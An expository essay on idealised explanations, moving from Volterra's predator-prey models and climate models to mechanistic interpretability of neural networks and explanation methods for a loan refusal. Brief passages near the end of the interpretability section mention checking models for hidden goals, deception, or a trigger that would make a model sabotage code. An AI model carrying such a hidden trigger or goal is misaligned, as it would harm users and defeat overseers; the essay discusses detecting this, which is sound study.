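Levins's way of checking simplifications was to compare models that simplify differently but share a biological assumption. He called a result that follows from all of them a *robust theorem*. The best-known example began with fish in the Adriatic. According to Räz (2017), in *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, fishery statistics showed that predators became more common relative to their prey during the First World War, when there was less fishing, and less common again when fishing resumed. The mathematician Vito Volterra explained this with a pair of equations, which we can write as

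$$\frac{dx}{dt} = rx - axy, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = abxy - my$$

Here $x$ is the number of prey, $y$ the number of predators, $r$ the rate at which prey would multiply if there were no predators, $a$ the rate at which predators catch them, $b$ the number of new predators for each prey eaten, and $m$ the predators' death rate. Neither number changes when

$$x = \frac{m}{ab}, \qquad y = \frac{r}{a}$$

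So the number of prey depends on how fast predators die, and the number of predators depends on how fast prey multiply. If $r = 1$, $m = 0.5$, $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.5$, the balance is 10 prey and 10 predators. A pesticide that kills both at a rate of 0.2 lowers $r$ to 0.8 and raises $m$ to 0.7, which moves the balance to 14 prey and 8 predators. There are more prey even though the pesticide kills them. In this model the two populations usually rise and fall in endless cycles, but their averages over a cycle equal the balance point, so the averages shift in the same way. Fishing has the same effect as the pesticide, and the war interrupted fishing.

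Ecologists now call this result the *Volterra principle*. The model is unrealistic in several ways, one of which is that prey multiply without limit if nothing eats them. We can correct this by replacing $r$ with $r(1 - x/K)$, where $K$ is the largest number of prey that the environment can support. If $K$ is 40, the principle still holds:

| Model | Before the pesticide | After the pesticide |
|---|---|---|
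| No limit on prey | 10 prey, 10 predators | 14 prey, 8 predators |
| Limit of 40 prey | 10 prey, 7.5 predators | 14 prey, 4.5 predators |

Weisberg and Reisman (2008) distinguish three kinds of robustness in *The Robust Volterra Principle*. A result has *parameter robustness* if it survives changes to numbers such as $r$ and $a$, and *structural robustness* if it survives changes to the causes in the model, such as adding a limit on prey. It has *representational robustness* if it also appears in a different mathematical framework. They found the Volterra principle in computer simulations where individual animals follow partly random rules, and concluded that it is robust in all three ways.

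Other results are more fragile. A common model of population growth implies that, in a changing environment, species able to multiply faster have smaller average populations. In the model, these species also die off faster when there are more of them than the environment can support. Levins points out that the result can reverse if something outside the model kills the animals at a steady rate. Suppose this rate is 0.2 and the environment can support 100 animals. A species with a growth rate of 0.5 then settles at 60 animals, and one with a growth rate of 1 settles at 80.

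### What agreement between models proves

Levins summed up his method as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality* connects the phrase with old advice to left-wing readers of mainstream newspapers. Orzack and Sober objected that independent lies are still lies. A result implied by all the models must be true if one of the models is true. But if every model is false, as ecologists' models usually are, their agreement doesn't logically guarantee anything about real animals.

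Levins answered that he had never offered robustness as a replacement for evidence, only as a way to find out how far a result extends. This seems right, and the method is still useful for that. Before anyone added a limit on prey, a sceptic could suggest that the Volterra principle held only because prey could multiply for ever. The model with the limit rules that out. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni defend a similar practice in economics, where theorists replace one set of unrealistic assumptions with another to see whether they get the same result. *Strategies of model building in population genetics* goes further, describing robustness analysis as "if not confirmation, then something near enough". Houkes and Vaesen, in *Robust!*, warn that robustness analysis may have little or no value for evaluating models. Räz takes their main point to be that agreement within a family of models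 is only as credible as the family.

Räz proves that Weisberg's models with a limit on prey numbers, and with predators that can eat only so much, are special cases of one general model. The models agree because they share two assumptions: prey never multiply faster per head when there are more of them, and predators always catch more when prey are more common. Either assumption can be false. Animals that are very scarce may breed faster as their numbers rise, perhaps because they find mates more easily, and some prey, when numerous, are toxic to their predators or interfere with them. The principle can then fail, and agreement between models that share the assumptions would not reveal the failure.

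The models also agree about less than one might think. When predators can eat only so much, the two populations may settle into permanent cycles whose averages need not equal the balance point. The balance point still moves as the Volterra principle says, but the fishery statistics recorded actual fish, and it would take a further argument to show that their average numbers move in the same direction. (Critics have disputed the statistics themselves since 1927.)

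Adding more models reduces the risk of error less when the models share errors. Suppose each of five models has a 20% chance of giving a misleading result. If their errors are independent, all five results will be misleading only about once in 3,000 cases. But if there is a 10% chance that a shared assumption is wrong and makes all the results misleading, the risk that all are misleading stays at 10% or more however many models with the same assumption we add.

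Climate scientists have this problem on a large scale, because their models often share equations, code and ways of representing clouds. The philosopher Wendy Parker argued in 2011 that agreement between climate models does not by itself justify much more confidence in their predictions. Robert Wills and colleagues later found an error that many of the models seem to share. Observations show that the eastern tropical Pacific cooled slightly from 1979 to 2020, but the 16 models they examined generally simulated warming there. The difference was very unlikely to be due to the kind of chance variation that the models produce.

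### Adequate for a purpose

Parker has argued since 2009 that scientists should test whether a model is *adequate for a purpose*, not whether it is true, because they already know that it isn't. A model's adequacy can depend on who uses it and how, as well as on how well it represents its target. A detailed climate model may be excellent for studying storms but useless to a negotiator who has to compare a thousand policies overnight.

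For example, several of the climate models available for the 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) warm by more than 5°C in the long run if carbon dioxide doubles. The IPCC also used other evidence, and judged that the true figure is very likely between 2°C and 5°C and probably close to 3°C. In 2022 Zeke Hausfather and four other climate scientists called the models' excessive warming the "hot model" problem. They advised researchers to study what happens at a given level of warming whenever possible, and not to treat all the models' warming rates as equally credible. Although a hot model is a poor guide to when the world will be 2°C warmer, it may still be adequate for explaining how rainfall would differ in that world.

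On Parker's view, a model's match with past observations is useful evidence only if it bears on the model's purpose. A model that exaggerates both the warming from carbon dioxide and the cooling from air pollution may reproduce twentieth-century temperatures very well. It would still explain them wrongly, and it would overestimate future warming if the air became cleaner.

This approach is sensible, but it doesn't define success when the purpose is to explain something. A model could be adequate for persuading a committee and still be wrong about all the causes. Potochnik's requirement supplies part of the missing criterion, because omitted causes can undermine an explanation even if the audience isn't interested in them.

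### Whether partial explanations can be combined

Models that are adequate for different purposes may not combine into a single complete explanation. Levins expected a satisfactory theory to be a cluster of models, some giving alternative treatments of the same problem and others filling in details that the rest take for granted.

Harris sparrows are a good test. One way of explaining their mixed flocks was to use the Hawk-Dove model of dark, aggressive birds and pale, submissive ones, and the other was to look for genes that can produce either colour. Potochnik thinks biologists could give both explanations but not merge them.

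But they can't accept both without checking whether the two are compatible. The Hawk-Dove explanation assumes that colour is heritable. If the same genes can produce either colour, dark parents need not have dark offspring, so the assumption seems false. Someone who accepts both explanations has to say what the birds inherit instead.

The birds may inherit a rule, such as "grow dark feathers if less than a quarter of the flock is dark". With the illustrative values used earlier for food and injuries, the two colours do equally well when a quarter of the birds are dark. A flock in which every bird has the same genes and follows this rule would settle at about one dark bird in four, the same mixture that natural selection would produce among birds whose colours were fixed at birth.

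If sparrows worked like this, selection would explain why they have the rule, and the rule would explain why some of them become dark. This combined explanation would be less general than the Hawk-Dove model, because it would apply only to animals that adjust their colour or behaviour to those around them. The Hawk-Dove model also applies to animals that inherit a fixed strategy.

It may not always be possible to join partial explanations in this way. Nuclear physicists can calculate the energy of a nucleus from the liquid-drop model and then add a correction from the model of nearly independent particles. This combines the models' results, but the models still contradict each other. Combining the sparrow explanations required changing one assumption, from inherited colours to an inherited rule. Even biologists who keep the explanations separate need to make that change if the same genes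 produce both colours, because otherwise the Hawk-Dove explanation depends on an assumption that contradicts the other explanation.

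## Explaining what a neural network computes

Researchers who study an artificial neural network can record every cause of its output, while biologists who study sparrows can only guess at many of the causes they leave out. The network first turns its input into a list of numbers. Each of its several layers then multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers called *weights*, adds up the products, and usually changes the totals in some simple way, such as replacing negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers the network calculates for a particular input are its *activations*. A log of every weight, activation and operation would be a complete causal account of how the input led to the output.

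Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every weight at every step of training. They conclude that networks are hard to understand because their workings are complex, not because they are hidden. A log of every operation, like the transistor-level record of a microprocessor, doesn't show which operations mattered.

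*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines *mechanistic interpretability* as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Researchers usually look for *features* and *circuits*. Features are properties that the activations represent, such as a curve in an image, and circuits are connected parts of the network that together perform a task. Features rarely match single neurons, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

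### Adding by rotation

One of the field's best-known successes concerns clock arithmetic. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, and we can work this out with angles. On a clock face, 9 is at 270° and five hours is a turn of 150°. Together they make 420°, a full turn of 360° plus 60°, and 2 is at 60°.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to do such sums on a clock with 113 hours. The network was a transformer, the type behind most language models, but it had only one layer. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the remaining sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of late, sudden improvement *grokking*.

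Nanda and colleagues worked out that the network adds by rotation. It represents each number by the sine and cosine of an angle, combines these to get the sine and cosine of the total angle, and gives every possible answer $c$ a score:

$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

where the $\alpha_k$ are positive constants. A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest score.

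The network uses five values of $k$, which are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each is like a separate dial whose hand moves $k/113$ of a turn for every hour. An ordinary clock shows why extra dials help. Suppose that one dial moves 30° an hour, as usual, and another moves 150°. For 9 + 5, some of the possible answers score as follows:

| Possible answer | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° dial | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
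| 150° dial | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

With only the first dial, the right answer beats its nearest rival by 0.13. With both, it wins by 1.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. Of its 512 neurons, 433 each closely followed a formula built from sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the network's average error by 3% and didn't affect its accuracy. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network perform much worse, while keeping only those five cut the error by 70%.

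That last result shows that the explanation is also an idealisation, since it describes a cleaner network than the trained one. By Strevens's standard, this is acceptable if we want to explain why the network gets its sums right. It would matter if we wanted to explain the exact scores, because the formula leaves out about 5% of their variation.

The explanation also helped the researchers understand the grokking. Once they knew which frequencies mattered, they could measure how much the network relied on them at each stage of training. The rotation mechanism grew steadily between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on new sums stayed low. Accuracy jumped later, as the network lost the answers it had memorised. The training record already contained this evidence, but without the explanation nobody would have known to look for it.

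### The clock and the pizza

Another network that does the same sums may do them differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add on a clock with 59 hours. A standard transformer has a component called attention, which controls how much each part of the input contributes to a result. Attention lets the network multiply one input by another, and adding angles requires multiplication. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention so that both numbers always counted equally, the network still learned to add, but apparently by another method.

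On an ordinary clock, the midpoint of a straight line from 9 to 5 is halfway between the centre and 7. Other pairs that add up to 2 on the clock, such as 8 and 6 or 11 and 3, also have midpoints on the line that joins 7 to 1. The network only has to identify that line to find the answer. Zhong and colleagues called this algorithm the *Pizza*, because the lines divide the dial into slices, and called adding by rotation the *Clock*.

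The Pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the dial. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre, but so is the midpoint of 12 and 6, and these pairs have different sums. The scores for one dial show this weakness:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor shrinks to zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of a dial. Several dials help because numbers that are opposite on one need not be opposite on another. The altered network got 32.8% of the sums right with one dial and 91.4% with three. On each dial, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. Someone who had tried only the Clock formula might have considered 75% a fairly good fit.

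Later researchers dispute whether these are two different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, regard both as versions of a more abstract one, which resembles an old method for finding a number from its remainders. Suppose that a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder means the number could be 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second means it could be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 fits both. Similarly, each dial favours one group of answers, and the right answer is the one that all the dials favour.

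The same group later examined many networks in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), including a Clock and a Pizza that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both of these, the inputs to the neurons on one dial formed a flat disc, as they would if the network added the positions of the two points. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. If they are right, earlier researchers were correct about the dials and the final scores but probably misdescribed how the network combines the two numbers. However, Zhong and colleagues found that the distance between the two numbers affected the scores much more in one of their networks than in the other, and anyone who says that both use the same algorithm still has to explain that difference.

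Whether a network looks intelligible can also depend on how researchers describe its inputs. Networks that multiply on a clock seemed to use nearly every frequency at once, with no simple pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the mess comes from arranging the numbers in their usual order. On a seven-hour clock, for instance, we can arrange the numbers from 1 to 6 as powers of 3:

| Power of 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
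|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder after dividing by 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

To multiply 2 by 6, we add their powers, 2 and 3, and look in the column for power 5, which contains 5. This is correct because 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. Putting the numbers in this order turns multiplication into addition, so the network again uses only a few frequencies. Its weights are the same under both descriptions.

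### Testing an explanation by swapping

If two algorithms give the same answers, we have to look inside the network to find out which one it uses. *Causal abstraction* is a formal account of what to look for. A simple causal model is an abstraction of a network if we can match each variable in the model to a part of the network so that changing the variable always has the same effect as making the corresponding change to that part. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) turned this definition into an experimental method in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*.

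Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. We might suspect that it first calculates $S = a + b$ at some location and then adds $c$. To test this, we run the network on (4, 5, 6) and save the activations at that location. Then we run it on (1, 2, 3), but replace the activations there with the saved ones. If our hypothesis is right, $S$ changes from 3 to 9 while $c$ is still 3, so the network should output 12 instead of 6. They call this an *interchange intervention*.

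A single swap doesn't prove much. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is three more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so the network would also answer 12 if the location held the sum of any other two numbers. Swapping in activations from (4, 6, 9) separates these possibilities:

| What the location holds | Answer after swap from (4, 5, 6) | Answer after swap from (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 12 | 13 |
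| $a + c$ | 12 | 15 |
| $b + c$ | 12 | 16 |
| $a + b + c$ | 15 | 19 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 | 6 |

The hypothesis has to predict the result of every swap. If each input consists of three whole numbers from 0 to 9, there are a million ordered pairs of inputs to try. Even if every prediction were correct, that would not show that the network has already added $a$ and $b$, because if the location stored the two numbers separately, swapping both would give the same results as swapping their sum.

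In real networks, a value is often spread over many neurons that also carry other information. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) therefore defines a more flexible swap. Researchers translate the activations into a new set of variables, swap some of those variables, and translate the result back. They usually report the proportion of swaps whose results match the hypothesis's predictions.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tried this on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, after training it to add three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, perfectly. They could find each number separately up to the fourth of its twelve layers, but only the complete sum by the eleventh. No hypothesis about a partial sum was fully accurate in the layers between, though the one about $a + b$ was more accurate than those about the other two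 pairs, probably because the model processes the numbers from left to right. The hypothesis that a layer holds the complete sum passed every test at every layer, even where the three numbers were still separate. Pîslar and colleagues rightly treat it as trivial, since any set of activations that carries all the information about the input would pass.

They concluded that the network was in different states for different inputs, so they combined several simple causal models, each covering some of the inputs. For inputs that none of these models fitted, they used a model with no inner steps, which can't be wrong about the inside of the network because it makes no claim about it. They therefore had to choose between explaining more inputs and explaining fewer inputs more accurately.

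### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

Researchers often begin with a behaviour and look for the parts of the network responsible for it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022) asked how GPT-2 small continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model usually predicts "Mary". They found a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 *attention heads*, which are units that move information between words. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to turn attention away from "John", and others copy the remaining name.

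The researchers tested the circuit in three ways. Let $M$ be the whole model and $C$ the circuit. For any part of the model, let $F$ measure how far the model scores the right name above the wrong one when the researchers disable everything outside that part.

- *Faithfulness* requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model, so $F(C) \approx F(M)$.
- *Completeness* requires the two to stay alike when researchers remove the same parts from both, so $F(C \setminus K) \approx F(M \setminus K)$ for every set $K$ of the circuit's parts.
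- *Minimality* requires every part to be needed, so for each part there must be some set $K$ such that, with $K$ already removed, removing the part as well makes a large difference.

(People also use "faithfulness" more broadly, for how well any explanation matches what a model does internally.)

Completeness is necessary because the model has backup heads. When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that copy the name, other heads did much of the copying instead. A circuit without these backups could pass the test of faithfulness, since the main heads are enough on their own. But if we removed the main heads from both the model and the circuit, only the model would still often output "Mary".

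The circuit reached 87% of the model's performance. Completeness was harder to establish, because the circuit's 26 heads form about 67 million possible sets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tested a sample and found large differences between the circuit and the model for some sets they had chosen to be difficult. They acknowledged that their understanding still had gaps.

A circuit may also be faithful to the model only on the sentences that researchers used to find it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports tests of circuits that an automatic method found in GPT-2 using one version of this task and that researchers then tried on other versions. Scores of this kind are usually scaled so that the whole model scores 1. A circuit found with two-person sentences scored 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. A circuit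 found with sentences containing filler words scored 0.33 on the ordinary two-person sentences, higher than the circuit found with those sentences. These low scores may be due more to the method, which kept only 5% of the model's connections, than to GPT-2, but they are a good reason to specify which sentences a circuit is supposed to explain.

### Replacement models

In much larger models, individual neurons are too hard to interpret for this approach to work well. In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *circuit tracing*, a method for studying a model through a simplified copy. They train a second network to imitate part of the original model, using millions of features, only a few of which are active at a time and which researchers can often interpret by what they respond to. They then replace the original neurons with this second network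 and call the result a *replacement model*.

In an 18-layer test model, the best replacement's top prediction for the next word matched the original's only about half the time. To explain a particular output, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local* replacement model for that prompt. They copy the attention patterns from the original and add *error terms* equal to the difference between what the original neurons produced and what the features produced. With these corrections, the local model gives exactly the same output as the original.

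"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capital cities to produce "Austin". There was also a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. To check the Texas step, the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California in Haiku itself, and the model answered "Sacramento".

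If the error terms make no difference to the answer, the replacement model is false only about irrelevant details, and Strevens's defence of idealisation applies. Physicists can justify the ideal gas model this way because they know which forces between molecules it leaves out and can show that those forces hardly matter in a thin gas. With a replacement model, researchers can measure the size of an error term and its effect on the output, but they can't say what it represents, so it might hide an important step. The replacement model also copies the original's attention patterns, so it can't explain why the original attended to one word rather than another.

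The error terms guarantee that the local copy gives the right output, so a right output is no evidence in the copy's favour. The evidence comes from experiments on the original, like the one with California. If those succeed, the replacement has helped researchers find a real dependence, even if it describes much of the model wrongly. Until someone does them, it offers only a hypothesis. The Anthropic researchers said that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published cases were mostly successes. They would like to make the errors smaller, so their idealisation is closer to McMullin's Galilean kind than to one that scientists would want to keep.

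### When several explanations pass

Some networks have many explanations that pass the tests. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues exhaustively searched very small networks, including some that computed "exclusive or", whose output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could calculate this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking separately for the first input alone and the second input alone. The researchers found that several circuits in one network could reproduce its behaviour, that one circuit could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could pass the swapping tests.

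Causal abstraction depends on a translation between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. In the same year, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved a more worrying result, that under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm will match any network if the translation can be as complicated as we like. In one experiment, language models with random weights, which can't do the task with John and Mary at all, matched an algorithm for it in 100% of swaps.

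A complicated translation between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can run the algorithm itself, by recovering the original input from the activations, computing the required answer, and writing back whatever activations would produce it. Hilary Putnam made a similar point in 1988, arguing that without limits on how we match physical states to a program's states, almost any ordinary object runs every program of a certain simple kind. The natural remedy is to allow only simple translations. Many researchers use linear ones, which can rotate and stretch the activations but not do complicated calculations with them. This excludes the worst cases, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, which may not be true of everything they represent.

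It may be possible to tell whether two networks work alike without first knowing how either works. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test for this, they create new networks with the same interpretation by altering parts of a network that don't affect its behaviour on the task. Then they check whether the activations of the two original networks are about as similar to each other as they are to those of the altered copies.

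Sun and Toneva tried the test on transformers they had programmed by hand to recognise whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sorted the list and two looked for duplicates. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sorting programs had an average similarity of 0.43 with each other but only 0.01 with the duplicate-finders. They also compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on the task with John and Mary. Similarity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier findings that the families use different circuits. If the test is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one. But the test relied on earlier work to identify the parts that could be altered safely, and it doesn't reveal which algorithm two similar models share.

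How much non-uniqueness matters depends on whether the rival explanations disagree. If two descriptions of a network give the same answers to every what-if question we care about, we can use either. If they predict different results for some intervention, we should try that intervention. Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest that we may not need a unique explanation if we only want to predict and control a model. But the random networks show that prediction and control can't be the whole standard, because an explanation of how a model does something should not fit a model that can't do it.

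### Full or partial understanding

Many researchers originally hoped to reverse engineer whole networks, as a programmer might recover a program's source code. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka observe that most work so far has recovered only fragments. The network that added on a 113-hour clock had only one task, yet Nanda and colleagues noted that reverse engineering it took a great deal of manual effort.

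In December 2025 Nanda and his interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that they had moved away from trying to reverse engineer models completely. They now preferred to start with a practical problem, such as finding out whether a model has a hidden goal, and to judge methods by whether they helped solve it. Leo Gao of OpenAI argued in the same month that complete understanding was still worth pursuing. He and his colleagues had trained small transformers in which most of the weights were zero. The circuits for simple tasks in these sparse models were about sixteen times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The sparse models are far less capable than commercial models, so it is not yet known whether the approach will work for larger models.

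Philosophers have given a further reason to doubt that there is one complete explanation to find. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, criticise the assumption that a network has a single true division into parts. For example, a common method for extracting features gives broader or narrower ones depending on its settings. Some researchers think this means the real features have not been found yet. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the true one, and that the best way to divide a network depends on whether we want to control it, predict it or detect deception. They also recommend studying where a model's behaviour breaks down, since different algorithms can fail in different ways, as the Pizza algorithm does with opposite numbers.

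This makes sense for many questions. Someone who wants to know why a model answered "Austin" doesn't need an account of how it writes poetry. Simon and colleagues also think a theory of deep learning should leave out most details, just as a map can't be as large as the country it shows.

But the argument for partial explanations is weaker when the question is whether a model lacks some mechanism. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a model contains a trigger that would make it sabotage her code. If she finds one, she needs to understand only that part of the model. Otherwise, she has to consider everything her explanation left out, including backup heads that act only when others fail and error terms that nobody can interpret. She may still not need to understand the whole model, but she needs some reason to think that the parts she doesn't understand can't contain a trigger.

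## Simplified explanations of AI decisions

Most people affected by an AI system's decision can't inspect the system, and want an explanation they can use. Suppose a bank's program refuses a loan to anyone whose debts exceed one third of their annual income. Ana earns €27,000 a year and owes €10,000, which is 37.0% of her income, so the program refuses her. Real credit models use many more variables, but this rule is simple enough for us to check what the usual methods of explanation get right.

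### Three explanations of one refusal

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method called LIME, which approximates a model near a single case. It invents applicants who resemble Ana, runs the program on them, and fits a simple formula to the results. As *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) sets out, the formula $g$ should keep this sum small without becoming complicated:

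$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2$$

Here $f(z)$ is the program's result for an invented applicant $z$, and $\pi(z)$ is a weight that is larger for applicants closer to Ana. Suppose we invent four applicants and give them equal weight:

| Debts as a percentage of income | Earns €24,000 | Earns €30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Owes €9,000 | 37.5 | 30.0 |
| Owes €11,000 | 45.8 | 36.7 |

The best linear formula is then

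$$g = 37.5 - 1.39\,\Delta I + 3.75\,\Delta D$$

where $\Delta I$ and $\Delta D$ are the differences from Ana's income and debts in thousands of euros. Ana can learn from this that a thousand euros of debt matters 2.7 times as much as a thousand euros of income, which is true for small changes. She can also work out, correctly, that she would need to earn about €3,000 more.

But the formula assumes that every extra thousand euros of income lowers debt as a percentage of income by the same amount, and the bank's rule does not work that way. For someone who earned €60,000 and owed €10,000, the formula gives debts of −8% of income, when the real figure is 17%. The result also depends on how much the invented applicants' incomes differ from Ana's. If they earned €18,000 and €36,000 instead, the new formula would imply that Ana needs to earn €5,400 more. The bank's rule gives no basis for choosing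 one difference over another.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which borrows from game theory a way of dividing a payout among players. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) describes the payout as the difference between this prediction and the average one. To keep the sums short, suppose that the applicants we compare Ana with all earn €40,000 and owe €8,000. We replace their figures with hers, one at a time:

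| Debts as a percentage of income | Owes €8,000 | Owes €10,000, like Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Earns €40,000 | 20.0 | 25.0 |
| Earns €27,000, like Ana | 29.6 | 37.0 |

Switching to Ana's income adds 9.6 points if we do it first and 12.0 if we do it after switching the debts. SHAP takes the average, 10.8. Switching the debts adds 5.0 points if we do it first and 7.4 if we do it second, for an average of 6.2. The two averages add up to the gap of 17.0 points.

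Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing up the gap has certain desirable properties. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), one of these is local accuracy, which here means that the shares add up to the whole gap. But the proof doesn't determine whom to compare Ana with. If the people she is compared with earn €24,000 and owe €4,000, her debts add 23.6 points and her income subtracts 3.2. Both results are correct, because they answer questions with different contrast classes.

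The shares are also a poor guide to what Ana should do. Her income has the larger share in the first comparison, but either paying off €1,000 of debt or earning €3,000 more would get her the loan. The shares become harder to compute exactly as models grow, because the number of combinations doubles with each variable and passes a million at twenty. Lundberg and Lee therefore offered approximations that assume the variables are independent and the model is linear. Neither assumption holds for Ana's bank if people with higher incomes also tend to borrow more.

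A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change that would have reversed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving these to people affected by automated decisions. For Ana's income we solve

$$\frac{10{,}000}{I} = \frac{1}{3}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad I = 30{,}000$$

and the bank can tell her that it would have approved the loan if she had earned €3,000 more. This is exactly true, but it holds her debts fixed. If Ana borrowed €2,000 for a car so that she could take a job paying €30,000, her debts would be 40% of her income and the bank would refuse her again. There are also many other changes that would have worked, and which is the smallest depends on how we measure them. If a euro of income counts the same as a euro of debt, the smallest is to earn €300 more and owe €900 less.

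Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactuals to help people understand decisions, contest them and get better results in future. "Earn €3,000 more" helps most with getting a better result. If the bank had recorded Ana's debts wrongly, she could contest the refusal only if she knew that the program used them.

### Whether these explanations are idealisations or deceptions

Critics object that methods like LIME only rationalise a decision, because the simple model they produce may work quite differently from the one that made the decision. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) answers that scientists regularly gain understanding from idealised models. He argues that a simplified model does not need to match the original perfectly or use a similar algorithm.

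Ana's case partly supports him. The LIME formula contains no division, so it doesn't work the way the bank's program does, but it correctly shows that income and debts both matter and roughly how much. Like the ideal gas law, it is accurate within a limited range, with an error of at most 0.6 percentage points for incomes from €24,000 to €30,000 and debts from €9,000 to €11,000.

However, physicists know when the ideal gas law fails and by how much. Ana doesn't know this about the formula, and if the program were a large neural network, the bank might not know either. Even a small error can matter near a cut-off. Under the formula, Ana would have to pay off about €1,100, when €1,000 would be enough. Fleisher's defence therefore works only if somebody has checked the formula against the program over the range in which Ana will use it.

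Emily Sullivan and Khalifa have argued that idealisations have only practical value. In *SIDEs* (2024), Sullivan responds to critics who point out that AI explanation methods disagree with each other, are necessarily false and can be manipulated. She thinks falsehood alone is not what is wrong with these methods, since scientists use intentional distortions successfully. She wants researchers to evaluate whether a method's distortions belong to a successful idealisation or a deceptive explanation. She concludes that leading feature-attribution methods and counterfactual explanations currently fall short, and suggests remedies.

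Ana's SHAP values are a reasonable answer if she wants to know why her figure is so much higher than that of people who earn €40,000 and owe €8,000. If the bank gives her the same values as advice about what to change, they will probably mislead her, even though every number is correct. A bank could also choose the comparison group to make some variable look unimportant. So whether the explanation is deceptive depends on the question the bank presents it as answering, as well as on its accuracy.

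Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that organisations should use models people can understand directly, instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Part of her argument is that explanations of opaque models must be wrong, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original.

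That argument works against LIME, which replaces the model with another one, but not against the counterfactual, which is incomplete but true, like the short account of the coffee.

But Rudin's practical advice is hard to fault in Ana's case. The bank's whole rule is that an applicant's debts may not exceed a third of her income. Ana can use it to work out how a pay rise, a repayment or a car loan would affect her application, which none of the three methods allows her to do reliably. If a readable rule predicts repayment as accurately as an opaque model, the bank has little reason to use the opaque one. If it is less accurate, the bank will refuse more people who would have repaid, or lend to more who won't, and somebody has to weigh these extra mistakes against the benefit of a clear explanation. Rudin thinks readable models could replace opaque ones for some uses in criminal justice, healthcare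 and computer vision.

### What the law requires

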